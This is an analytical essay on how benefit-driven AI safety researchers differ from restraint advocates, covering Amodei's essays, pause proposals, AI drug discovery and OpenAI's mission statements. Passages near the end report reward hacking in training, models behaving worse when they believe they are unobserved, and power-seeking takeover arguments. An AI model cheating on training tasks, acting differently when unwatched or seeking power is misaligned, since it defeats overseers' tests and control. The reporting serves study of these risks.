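# AI safety researchers who want advanced AI built for its benefits, and how their values compare with those who want restraint

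## What it means to want AI both built and safe

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of a system they built. People in the field study how AI models behave, test them for dangerous abilities, design safeguards and draft rules for the companies that train them. Some took up the work because they want what advanced AI could bring, such as cures for disease and material abundance, and they see its dangers as the obstacle. Others think nobody should build the most powerful systems until strict conditions are met, and some of them doubt that anyone should build them at all.

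Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims that its designers or users intend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though writers draw the line in different places. Infobae's *Google pide un marco regulatorio global para prevenir desastres* (2026), a report on the views of Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, describes AGI as a system with cognitive abilities comparable to those of the human brain. Because this definition is about mental abilities rather than work, a system could meet one definition and not the other. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Frontier laboratories are the companies that train the most capable AI systems of their time,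 including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The argument that connects these terms is that safety research takes time. If developers never have enough of it to make the next generation of systems safe, Joe Carlsmith writes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), sooner or later a system escapes control and humanity dies or loses its power to decide anything. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself in the paper. People across AI safety accept some version of this reasoning but disagree about what follows from it.

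### Three groups

Effective accelerationists want people to develop technology, including AI, as fast as possible. The movement, known as e/acc, began in 2022 among pseudonymous writers on the social network now called X. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, its founders describe capitalism as a form of intelligence that finds and uses energy, and they want to speed that process up. They think regulators rely on crude models of a chaotic system, and that heavy regulation removes the variety the system needs to adapt. They also say they have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so they need not see it as a loss if machines replace people.

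Some AI safety researchers want advanced AI for its benefits and work on safety because they think its risks are an obstacle to those benefits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives this motive in his essays. In September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down and said his desire for the benefits was "undimmed", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

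Researchers who favor restraint want the world to delay the most powerful systems, or never build them, unless strict conditions are met. At a public panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on training frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

Outsiders easily confuse benefit-driven researchers with accelerationists, because both talk about abundance, and with restraint-minded researchers, because both talk about extinction. The labels describe people's priorities, and some people are hard to classify. Carlsmith, for example, wants governments and companies to develop ways to slow down (he calls this "building the brakes"), but he disagrees with advocates who want the safety community to abandon nearly all technical work and campaign for restraint instead.

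### Halt, pause and pacing

Carlsmith uses the term "capability restraint" for limits on how powerful AI systems under development may become. It covers three policies. A halt stops development indefinitely, a pause stops it temporarily, and pacing deliberately slows it.

All three had prominent supporters in 2026. On 28 July employees of frontier companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison recorded 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signers wanted the ability to slow down later but, as the commentary in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out, did not ask for a change of speed now. In September Amodei went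 further and called for a slowdown, though he expected progress to stay fast, according to remarks quoted by Infobae.

Senator Bernie Sanders thought even pacing was too little. In a post that appears in The Tribune's *Direction is correct*, he compared it to easing off the accelerator on the way to a cliff, and demanded a temporary pause on advanced AI and an indefinite ban on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, had already gathered more than 50,000 signatures for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. That prohibition is a halt because it has no end date, though it does have conditions for lifting it.

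Carlsmith distrusts the idea of a single pause in which researchers solve alignment, after which the race resumes as before. He would prefer to require developers to get approval before moving to each new level of capability. They would have a real route to approval, and the standard could shift if unapproved projects elsewhere were catching up. Under this design, a pause and a halt would differ only in how long developers fail to meet the standard.

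Who imposes the restraint also matters. A company ahead of its rivals can slow down alone and use the time for safety work, but only until they catch up. It can also stop competing and accept that it will fall behind. Restraining the whole field requires an agreement or a regulator, and no international regulator has that power.

### Principled and causal beliefs

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on experts and international policy, offers a way to sort disagreements of this kind. His subject was the epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise whose shared beliefs shape what governments do. Members share principled beliefs, which concern what is good or right and so give them a reason to act. They share causal beliefs, which concern how a problem arises and which policies would lead to which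 results. They also agree on how to weigh evidence, and they work on a common set of policy problems. Haas used the two kinds of belief to tell such communities from other groups:

| | Shared causal beliefs | No shared causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared principled beliefs** | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| **No shared principled beliefs** | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, government agencies and bureaucratic coalitions |

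Better evidence could in principle bring benefit-driven and restraint-minded researchers together if they want the same things and disagree only about the danger. In that case, AI safety as a whole belongs in the top right cell. If they agree about the danger but want different things, the field looks more like a profession, and experiments won't resolve their disagreement.

Haas also argued that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if findings undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. His example was whaling, where whale scientists, managers of the whaling industry and environmental lobbyists all took part, but only the scientists fitted his definition. Mai'a Davis Cross's *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (2013) found that the idea had evolved little since 1992 and that most research on it had looked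 narrowly at groups of scientists. Haas's scheme is useful here for sorting beliefs, but his prediction about who would withdraw is best treated as a hypothesis.

A single causal belief can matter a great deal. Carlsmith gives the example of a race between two countries, in which the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

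Suppose two advisers in your country have identical values. Both score extinction at 0, survival on their own country's terms at 100, survival on the rival's terms at 60 and survival on shared terms at 80. These scores are invented. The rival has agreed to go slowly. The first adviser accepts Carlsmith's percentages, which put the risk of extinction at 10% if both countries hold back and 50% if yours rushes. For her, holding back is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72 and rushing is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, so she recommends restraint. The second adviser thinks going slowly adds little safety, because researchers learn to control advanced systems mainly by working on them. He puts the risk under mutual restraint at 45%, which makes holding back worth only 0.55 × 80 = 44, so he recommends building. With these scores, the advice changes once the estimated risk under mutual restraint passes 37.5%.

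A difference in values can produce the same split. Suppose a third adviser accepts the 10% but dislikes the rival so much that he scores survival on its terms at 20 and survival on shared terms at 50. Restraint is then worth 0.9 × 50 = 45, and he too recommends building. The second adviser reaches that recommendation because of an estimate and the third because of a value, but a reader who saw only the recommendation could not tell which was which.

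### Three questions about motive

Questions about imaginary cases can separate people whose policies look alike.

**Would the person still want to build AI if nobody else were building it?** If the rival in Carlsmith's model breaks its word and rushes, all three advisers recommend building, since rushing is still worth 50 and letting the rival win is worth at most 0.4 × 60 = 24. Competition hides the difference between them, because without a rival the first adviser would no longer recommend building.

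A person who answers no to this question is building defensively and should welcome a way out of the race. Whether one exists depends on the incentives each side faces. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by rushing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks AI may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side does best to cooperate if the other does too, because a catastrophe would be so bad for both. He adds that a player who thinks the risk is unreal would rush in either case. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a consensus among AI's builders that a laboratory would lose too much by slowing down alone. A laboratory head who says this has explained why he won't stop first, but not whether he would want to stop if everyone did.

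**Would the person accept a halt if someone could enforce it?** This question is meant to set aside the objection that a halt would never work, which is harder than it looks. When Hendrycks called for his pause, the neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak replied, according to Constantin, that a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Hodak's reply could rest on a belief that nothing milder would work, or on a principle that no gain in safety could justify such a state. A fair version of the question therefore has to include what enforcement would involve. Carlsmith sees some hope for less drastic enforcement because frontier AI depends on large quantities of specialised chips from a narrow supply chain, but he also worries that international restraint would concentrate power.

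People who want AI's benefits can also support slowing its development. Hassabis expects AI to bring "a new age for humanity", but he has also proposed that laboratories coordinate a slowdown if tests of new models uncover major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. The article describes him as open to a mandated pause, though that falls short of agreeing to a halt.

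Some advocates of restraint see it as a way to reach superintelligence safely, while others want to do without superintelligence. Carlsmith is in the first group. He also describes Anthony Aguirre's proposal to give up systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and to seek most of the benefits from "tool AI" instead.

A refusal needs a follow-up question, because the person may object to superintelligence itself or may just not believe it will ever be safe. A definition can also rule out the question of whether someone would want a safe superintelligence. Sanders, in The Tribune, defined superintelligence partly by its ability to operate "beyond our control", which makes a safe one close to a contradiction.

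An accelerationist would probably answer yes to the first question, no to the second and yes to the third, but see no reason for the third to mention safety. Restraint-minded researchers would answer no to the first, at least for the most powerful systems, and yes to the second, but they disagree among themselves on the third. Benefit-driven researchers should answer yes to the first and third, but are likely to disagree among themselves on the second.

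### Public statements and private motives

Nearly all the evidence about motives in this debate comes from what people chose to publish, and many of them have money or reputation at stake. In one essay, Amodei warned of the trap created by the trillions of dollars in AI. Quartz wrote that the essay was also "a positioning statement". Amodei could have written the passage because his own industry alarms him, because he wants his company to look like the responsible one, or both. An episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking was partly about how to interpret chief executives who warn of catastrophe and keep racing.

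Joint letters reveal even less about any one signer. Fortune (2026) called the wording of "Pacing the Frontier" "notably careful and slightly vague". A researcher who wants AI's benefits could sign it to protect them, and a colleague who wants restraint could sign it as a first step towards a halt.

A statement shows which reasons someone will defend in public, and sometimes it contains a promise that others can check. Amodei's September essay came with a commitment to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's systems, and outsiders can see whether the company keeps it. No statement shows how much salary, shares or loyalty to colleagues influences the person making it, who may not know either. An interest in the outcome does not make an argument wrong, and Carlsmith defends restraint that would burden his own employer.

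Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence, though still incomplete. According to Hindustan Times, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was quitting the industry because he feared that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they could not control. His departure is good evidence that he took the danger seriously, but it doesn't show whether he hoped for superintelligence in thirty years or hoped that nobody would ever build it.

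## The argument from cured disease and abundance

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worked in biology and neuroscience before he turned to AI, and he has written at length about the benefits he hopes it will bring. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he complains that people take him for a pessimist because he talks so much about danger. He says he concentrates on the risks largely because they are "the only thing standing between us" and a future he considers fundamentally good. On this view, safety work is a means of reaching that future, so if advanced AI were proved harmless, Amodei would still want to build it but would no longer have this reason to do safety research.

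Another reason Amodei talks mostly about risk is that he thinks market forces will bring AI and many of its benefits whatever any one person does. The severity of the risks is still undecided, so he thinks effort spent on them makes more difference. Someone who shares all his hopes could still doubt that markets will deliver the benefits, since they pay much better for cancer drugs in rich countries than for malaria vaccines in poor ones. Amodei also worries, reasonably, that the head of an AI company who lists AI's wonders will sound like a propagandist.

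### What more intelligence can speed up

Amodei writes about "powerful AI" because he finds the term AGI imprecise and overhyped. He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do whatever a person could do from a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments. It could complete tasks that take weeks on its own, asking for clarification when necessary. It would have no body, but it could control robots and laboratory equipment. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, alone or in teams. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026. His medical forecast covers the first five to ten years after such a system exists.

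Amodei thinks people who expect a machine like this to transform the world within days forget how long it takes to build hardware and run experiments. Others expect it to add very little because data and social habits already limit progress, which he finds equally implausible. He instead borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both pilots and planes, so another pilot adds nothing if there is no plane to fly. Amodei similarly asks how much extra intelligence adds to a task while everything else stays the same, which he calls the marginal return to intelligence.

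Several things other than a lack of intelligence can limit progress. Experiments on cells and animals can go only as fast as the biology allows, and scientists often have to do experiments in sequence because each one builds on the last. Sometimes the data don't exist. Particle physicists, for example, have many ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Chaotic systems are very hard to predict, almost regardless of the predictor's intelligence. Laws, habits and governments slow things down, sometimes for good reasons, and the laws of physics can't be changed. Amodei expects AI to get around some of these limits in time, for instance by inventing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments.

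### A century of biology in a decade

Biology is complex, its experiments are slow and its data is messy, and many biologists have doubted that AI can do more than analyse the data people give it. Amodei replies that he is imagining a virtual biologist rather than a tool for data analysis. It would design experiments, tell people or robots to run them, and invent new methods.

He then argues that a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology, such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, a bacterial defence that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. He guesses that about one such discovery arrives each year and that together they account for more than half of that progress. He thinks a lack of talent limits them. The same few people often make them repeatedly, which suggests skill. Biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years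 to realise that they could edit genes with it. Many successful projects also began as side projects with few resources, so money can't have been the main thing they needed. Because most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, many teams could work on them at once.

He concludes from this that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. At that rate, five to ten years would bring 50 to 100 years' worth of progress, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He is very sceptical that a century of progress could happen in one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

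The whole forecast depends on the tenfold figure, which Amodei offers as a guess. His evidence shows that talent matters, but not how much. Part of the CRISPR delay may have been spent waiting for other tools and knowledge, so a cleverer biologist might have shortened only some of it.

A newly discovered drug also has to be tested before it can become a treatment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug takes five years to find and eight years to test. If AI makes the search ten times faster but doesn't speed up the testing, the total falls only from 13 years to 8.5. Amodei's argument can still hold, because companies could test many drugs at the same time. After a first wait of about eight years, ten times as many treatments would arrive each year. But that would take far more patients, clinics and money than trials now use, unless the trials got smaller.

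Amodei thinks clinical trials would go faster with better drugs, because much of their slowness comes from having to measure drugs that barely work. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of a drug's effect, so a drug that works three times as well can be tested on about a ninth as many people. Regulators also move faster when results are striking, as when they approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. Amodei allows about a year per drug from start to finish. This is easier to believe for an infection that lasts weeks than for Alzheimer's disease or ageing, where it takes years to show that even a superb drug prevented anything. He acknowledges this difficulty with ageing and hopes researchers will find biological markers that show early whether a treatment is slowing it.

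### Five areas, with falling confidence

Amodei is surest about physical health. He expects scientists to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut both cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, and prevent Alzheimer's, though existing damage may be hard to reverse. He also thinks the human lifespan could double to about 150 years. He bases this mostly on the twentieth century, when life expectancy nearly doubled, but admits that the earlier gain came largely from saving children and that the next would have to come from slowing ageing. He applies the same reasoning to mental health and expects cures for most mental illness, though conditions rooted in the structure of the brain may be harder to cure.

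He is less confident about poverty, because economies are complicated and corruption can defeat a good plan. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is economic growth of 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years. At that rate, the region's income per person would rise from the $2,000 he cites to roughly $12,400 in ten years, which is close to China's level. It would reach only about $5,000 in five years, so the low end of his range is too short.

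On peace and government, he sees no strong reason to think that AI favours democracy, since it could just as easily help governments spread propaganda and watch their citizens. He wants a coalition of democracies to get ahead in AI and use it to gain military superiority, while offering a share of the benefits to other countries that support its efforts to promote democracy. He has the fewest answers about work. He thinks people can find meaning in things a machine does better, as they already do when they play games against stronger players. He has no settled idea of how they would earn a living once AI can do everything cheaply, and thinks a universal basic income would probably be only a small part of the solution.

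Amodei concedes that his vision "embodies values and political choices that not everyone will agree with", but the medical part contains few of them. Almost nobody wants children to die of a preventable disease. People are more likely to disagree on principle about a lifespan of 150 years, redesigning ordinary human moods, or one group of countries dominating the rest, even if those countries are democratic. Amodei is also most confident about the uncontroversial parts of his vision, which helps to explain why people so often argue for advanced AI by talking about cancer.

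### What the second essay changed

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei supposed that everything had gone right. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), which he published fifteen months later, covers the risks. He keeps the same definition of powerful AI and asks what a national security adviser would fear if 50 million such geniuses appeared in one country. The AI might pursue hostile aims of its own. Terrorists could use it to kill, and a dictator or a company could use it to seize power. Even a peaceful AI might wreck the job market or change the world faster than people can cope with. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei was still optimistic, provided that governments and AI leaders took the threats more seriously.

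He still sees "a hugely better world on the other side" and thinks the odds of reaching it are good if people act decisively and carefully. But he adds that the benefits and the dangers come partly from the same abilities. His main example is biology. At present, he argues, the people who could make a plague have usually spent years in training and have careers to lose, while the people who would want to release one mostly lack the skill. An AI that can guide anyone through the work of a virologist would remove that protection, and such an AI is uncomfortably close to the virtual biologist of the first essay. Developers can try to make a system that helps with vaccines and refuses to help with weapons, but what it knows about vaccines will also apply to weapons.

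He also sees dangers in the medical progress he looks forward to. A much longer lifespan or a drug that raises intelligence would change society very quickly, and an attempt to make people smarter might also make them less stable or hungrier for power.

In January Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He asked for limited rules, starting with laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices and the problems they find, and for stronger rules if stronger evidence of danger appeared. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was calling for a slowdown. His policy changed a lot while his stated goal stayed the same, as you would expect if his policy depends mainly on his beliefs about cause and effect. Outsiders can't rule out that it changed because his company's interests did.

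Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Amodei describes AlphaFold as perhaps the most powerful existing example of AI transforming biology. Like Amodei, Hassabis has great hopes for AI and is willing to slow down. AlphaFold supports the general case for AI in science better than it supports Amodei's particular forecast. It does one job and has no plans of its own, so people who want restraint can also cite it as evidence that narrow tools could bring many of the benefits.

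### What AI had done for medicine by late 2026

No one can yet say whether Amodei's forecast is right, because it depends on an AI system that, in January 2026, he still thought was at least a year or two away. But weaker systems have been helping to find drugs for years, and their record gives some evidence about whether the early steps in his argument are right.

As of October 2026, no drug that AI had discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Few had even reached human trials, Bilodeau wrote in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026), and one closely watched treatment for the nerve disease ALS had failed at an early stage. China had gone further. Its regulator gave conditional approval to a COVID drug, Mprosevir, which Global Times' *China's first AI-assisted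 innovative drug approved for marketing* presented as a national milestone. (Global Times is a state newspaper.)

| Drug | Condition | What AI did | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mprosevir | COVID-19 | Narrowed more than 100 candidates to nine and helped to refine the chosen one | Conditional approval in China |
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Helped to assess more than 13,000 compounds | FDA decision due in early 2027 |
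| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody | Phase 3 results expected in late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Rentosertib | Scarring of the lungs | Proposed both the target in the body and the molecule | Phase 3 results expected in October 2029 |
| VRG50635 | ALS | Identified the candidate | Failed to get beyond an early trial |

The two drugs that are furthest along owe only part of their discovery to AI. The team behind Mprosevir planned from the start to combine AI with another screening method, which cut a library of 49 billion compounds to about a hundred. AI then picked nine of those, and six proved highly active. The team kept using AI during the two years of refinement and testing that followed. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* is about zasocitinib, which looks like a good drug. Takeda, which owns it, says about 70% of patients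 had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. But Nimbus, the firm that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics simulations, and its head of research told the trade press that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use".

Rentosertib is the better test because AI suggested both the biological target and the drug. Singh (2026) reports in *AI in drug discovery* that the developer, Insilico Medicine, went from a target to a candidate drug in 18 months, compared with three to four years using traditional methods. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on a placebo. The next trial, in which about 320 patients each take the drug or a placebo for a year, began in September 2026, and the organisers expect the main results three years later. AI roughly halved the time needed to find a candidate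 drug, but it has not shortened the year needed to observe how patients' lung disease progresses in this trial.

Success rates matter even more than speed. According to FDA figures reproduced by AIAIAI.FYI, about 70% of drugs in phase 1 move on, as do 33% in phase 2 and 25% to 30% in phase 3, so about six in every hundred drugs that enter trials get through all three phases. A tenfold rise in new medicines would therefore need ten times as many drugs in trials, a success rate of around 60%, or some mixture of the two. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reported, on limited data, that 45% of drugs from AI-focused companies got past phase 2, against 29% across the industry. If that held up and nothing else changed, it would yield about 50% more drugs. But Bilodeau noted that although AI drugs have tended to do better than others in phase 1, the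 advantage might not last into later trials.

Drug companies are cautious too. Singh found that in several partnerships with headline values above $5 billion, the buyer paid only 2% up front and owed the rest only if the drugs worked. Some of AI's more impressive time savings are also small compared with the whole process. According to Anthropic, Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut the time needed to write clinical study documents from more than ten weeks to ten minutes (Buntz, *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences with human-level performance at some tasks*, 2025). Ten weeks is about 2% of a ten-year development programme.

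So far, AI has made one stage of drug development two or three times as fast, and the later stages still take years. That fits what Amodei wrote about bottlenecks but doesn't yet support his belief that intelligence will find ways around them. But this evidence is far behind the technology. Nimbus identified its psoriasis compound in 2020, long before anyone had AI agents that could work alone for hours. Patients will not find out what the AI of 2026 can do for medicine until the early 2030s, and governments may have to decide whether to restrain AI before then.

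### The disputed enzyme

Anthropic offered a more recent example in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* described how about 950 agents running on Claude spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and chose 20 for closer study, work that Anthropic said would have taken an expert weeks or months. One agent noticed a string of short repeating sequences next to the gene for an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria, an arrangement that looks a little like CRISPR. Amodei told the UN Security Council that the finding was "preliminary" but might lead to a new way of editing genes.

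Outside scientists were interested but wary. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, said the results "don't demonstrate gene editing" (Scripps News, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Anthropic's researchers didn't know what the system does.

Then Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. In a New York Times article that The Irish Times carried as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said that he and his colleagues had regularly used Anthropic's models for the last three of those years, and that he had shown Claude drafts of his dissertation and an unpublished paper. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it had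 not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre accepted that he couldn't be sure and that "coincidences happen". According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work. The company acknowledged that others had already identified the enzyme. It claimed credit only for noticing the repeats beside it, which Mestre says he had seen more than a year earlier.

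Whether Claude found the result independently matters more for Amodei's forecast than who found it first. If it did, a machine found in a day something that specialists already knew and had considered worth years of study. If Mestre's drafts somehow guided Claude, the episode shows very little about discovery. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing the prompts and the agents' full records.

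Even if Claude did work alone, Amodei's own account of CRISPR's history is a reason for some caution. Biologists knew about CRISPR for 25 years before anyone realized they could edit genes with it. Claude's enzyme is still at an early stage, and Mestre's four years with it suggest that noticing the system was quicker than understanding it. Powerful AI may do the understanding as well, as Amodei would answer, but in this case human scientists did all the laboratory experiments.

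### Häggström's objection

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who has written about AI risk for years, wants far more caution than Amodei does but accepts much of the case for benefits. In *Full speed ahead!*, a post that also attacks a recent paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence, Häggström writes that the prospects for radical life extension "do look excellent" if someone builds an aligned superintelligence. He disputes how Amodei deals with that condition.

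Häggström is referring to the theory of instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, more resources and no risk of being switched off. An AI that learns to pursue many different goals may therefore learn to seek power, and a superintelligent one could take it from us. Amodei calls this a vague argument about incentives that people mistake for proof. He writes that people who don't build AI every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often neat stories turn out to be wrong, and that he has become sceptical of theorising about AI systems after working with them for more than a decade. Häggström sees this reply as part "it's complicated" and part appeal to authority. He says nobody denied that there were complications. If Amodei has learned from laboratory work that the theory is likely to fail in ways that favour humanity, Häggström argues, he should explain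 his reasoning to everyone else.

It's a good objection to the passage Häggström quotes, but Amodei gives a reason in the next paragraph. He says the theory assumes an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, and that Anthropic's researchers have found something different. A model first learns from an enormous amount of human writing and picks up many humanlike characters, or personas. Later training mostly selects among these personas rather than installing a new goal. It can also teach the model how to go about a task, so the model doesn't have to work out for itself that power would help.

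He cites an experiment in support. Anthropic trained Claude in settings where it could cheat, and told it not to. Claude cheated, apparently concluded that it was a bad person, and began to misbehave in other ways. The researchers fixed the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could and explaining that this would help them understand the training environment. Few people would have predicted this behavior from a theory of rational goal-seeking.

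But the experiment's surprising result isn't reassuring, because it shows that theorists can't foresee how training will turn out and suggests that developers can't either. Amodei more or less accepts this. He thinks a model could become dangerous in some odd way, such as by imitating the rebellious machines in science fiction. He also expects models to become more coherent as they take on longer tasks, which would bring them closer to the single-minded agent of the theory he criticises. He concludes that misalignment is "a real risk with a measurable probability", but doesn't give a number.

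Amodei and Häggström both believe that a catastrophe is possible. They disagree about how likely it is and, more fundamentally, about what should count as evidence. Amodei trusts experiments on real models over arguments from first principles. But he reports in his own essay that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes tell that it was being tested, and that another model behaved worse after researchers altered its internal state so that it no longer believed it was being evaluated. If a model can behave better when it believes it is being tested, the experiments Amodei relies on could mislead him in the case that worries Häggström. Haas expected members of an expert community to agree on how to weigh evidence, but AI safety researchers have no such agreement on this question.

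Häggström also thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's people, and he fears that Amodei has the kind of personality that would go ahead without asking. Amodei does want some democratic control. He asks those who believe in the risks to persuade their fellow citizens and pass laws, and he writes that AI companies themselves need a good deal of scrutiny. But he is talking about legislation in democracies, while Häggström would give everyone on Earth a say, including people who live under governments that Amodei hopes to outpace. They could still disagree about who should decide even if they agreed on the probability of every outcome.

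## What laboratory mission statements say about benefit and safety

Amodei wrote his essays in his own name, but the companies that train frontier models also publish statements of purpose, and most of these mention both benefit and safety. A company that wants the benefits and treats safety as a condition has to stop building, and give up those benefits, if it can't meet the condition. A company whose goal is safety could reach it by building nothing, so it needs a separate reason to build. OpenAI and Google DeepMind put benefit first. Anthropic has used both orders in different documents, and Safe Superintelligence doesn't mention benefits.

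### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, published a Charter in 2018 that describes its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company would try to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. Benefit is the goal in the Charter, and safety is a condition that OpenAI promised to do the research needed to meet. OpenAI chose to build AI rather than only advise on it because it thought it had to be at the cutting edge to deal with AGI's effects on society, and that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

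In the Charter's most unusual promise, OpenAI said it would stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project came close to building AGI first. OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". Case-by-case agreements would set the details, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI later grouped this promise with a cap it then had on shareholders' returns. It hoped the promise would make it less likely to race, and that the cap would remove a reason to release something catastrophically dangerous for money.

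OpenAI promises to stop competing with a project that is ahead in building AGI and to help it instead, which few companies do. The promise makes sense for people who mainly want AGI's benefits, because they should care more about whether someone builds it well than about who does. But it doesn't allow for leaving AGI unbuilt, and OpenAI's help might let the leading project finish sooner. The promise also wouldn't apply if the leading project was careless or if OpenAI itself was ahead. Someone who favors restraint could welcome having one fewer competitor in the race and still ask what happens if nobody can make AGI safe.

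OpenAI would also find it hard to tell when to act. Suppose it estimates that a careful rival has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and that its own chance is 65%. The rival has passed the suggested threshold, but OpenAI could argue that the rival isn't about to get there first. The promise would do the most good in a close race like this, but that is also where OpenAI could most easily claim it doesn't apply.

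*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new list published by OpenAI's chief executive in April 2026, keeps the mission but leaves out the promise to assist a rival. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. That goes further than Altman did, because he didn't withdraw the promise, and the Charter containing it was still on OpenAI's website in June. But Altman didn't mention the omission in the document, even though he wrote there that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change".

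One possible reason for the omission is that the promise conflicts with Altman's current priority, which is to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". If OpenAI joined the leading project, fewer organisations would control the most powerful AI. Earlier that month, according to Euronews, Altman had written on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. The Charter also warned about concentrated power, but OpenAI was then worried enough about a race to promise to help someone else win it, whereas by 2026 Altman seemed more worried about a single winner.

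The new principles allow for more restraint than the Charter did in one respect. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". That sounds like a pause, and the Charter had no equivalent. However, Altman didn't say what would trigger it or what OpenAI would do if the others refused to take part.

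### "Safely" in the tax filings

American nonprofits have to describe their mission in an annual tax return. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) collected OpenAI's descriptions from 2016 to 2024 and found six different versions.

In 2016 OpenAI said it wanted to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without being constrained by a need to make money. It also wanted to help the world build safe AI and to share its plans openly. It dropped the part about openness in 2018. In 2021 it stopped mentioning helping the world build safe AI and said it would develop and deploy safe AI itself. In 2022 it added the word "safely", making its mission to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", and the same phrase appears in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023. The 2024 return reduced the statement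 to a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

OpenAI dropped "safely" from its mission statement. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connected the change with the company's restructuring into a for-profit business. The removal is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested, because the word had appeared in only two tax returns. The new statement is also nearly identical to the mission in the 2018 Charter, which never included "safely", so OpenAI may just have replaced an old description with its standard one.

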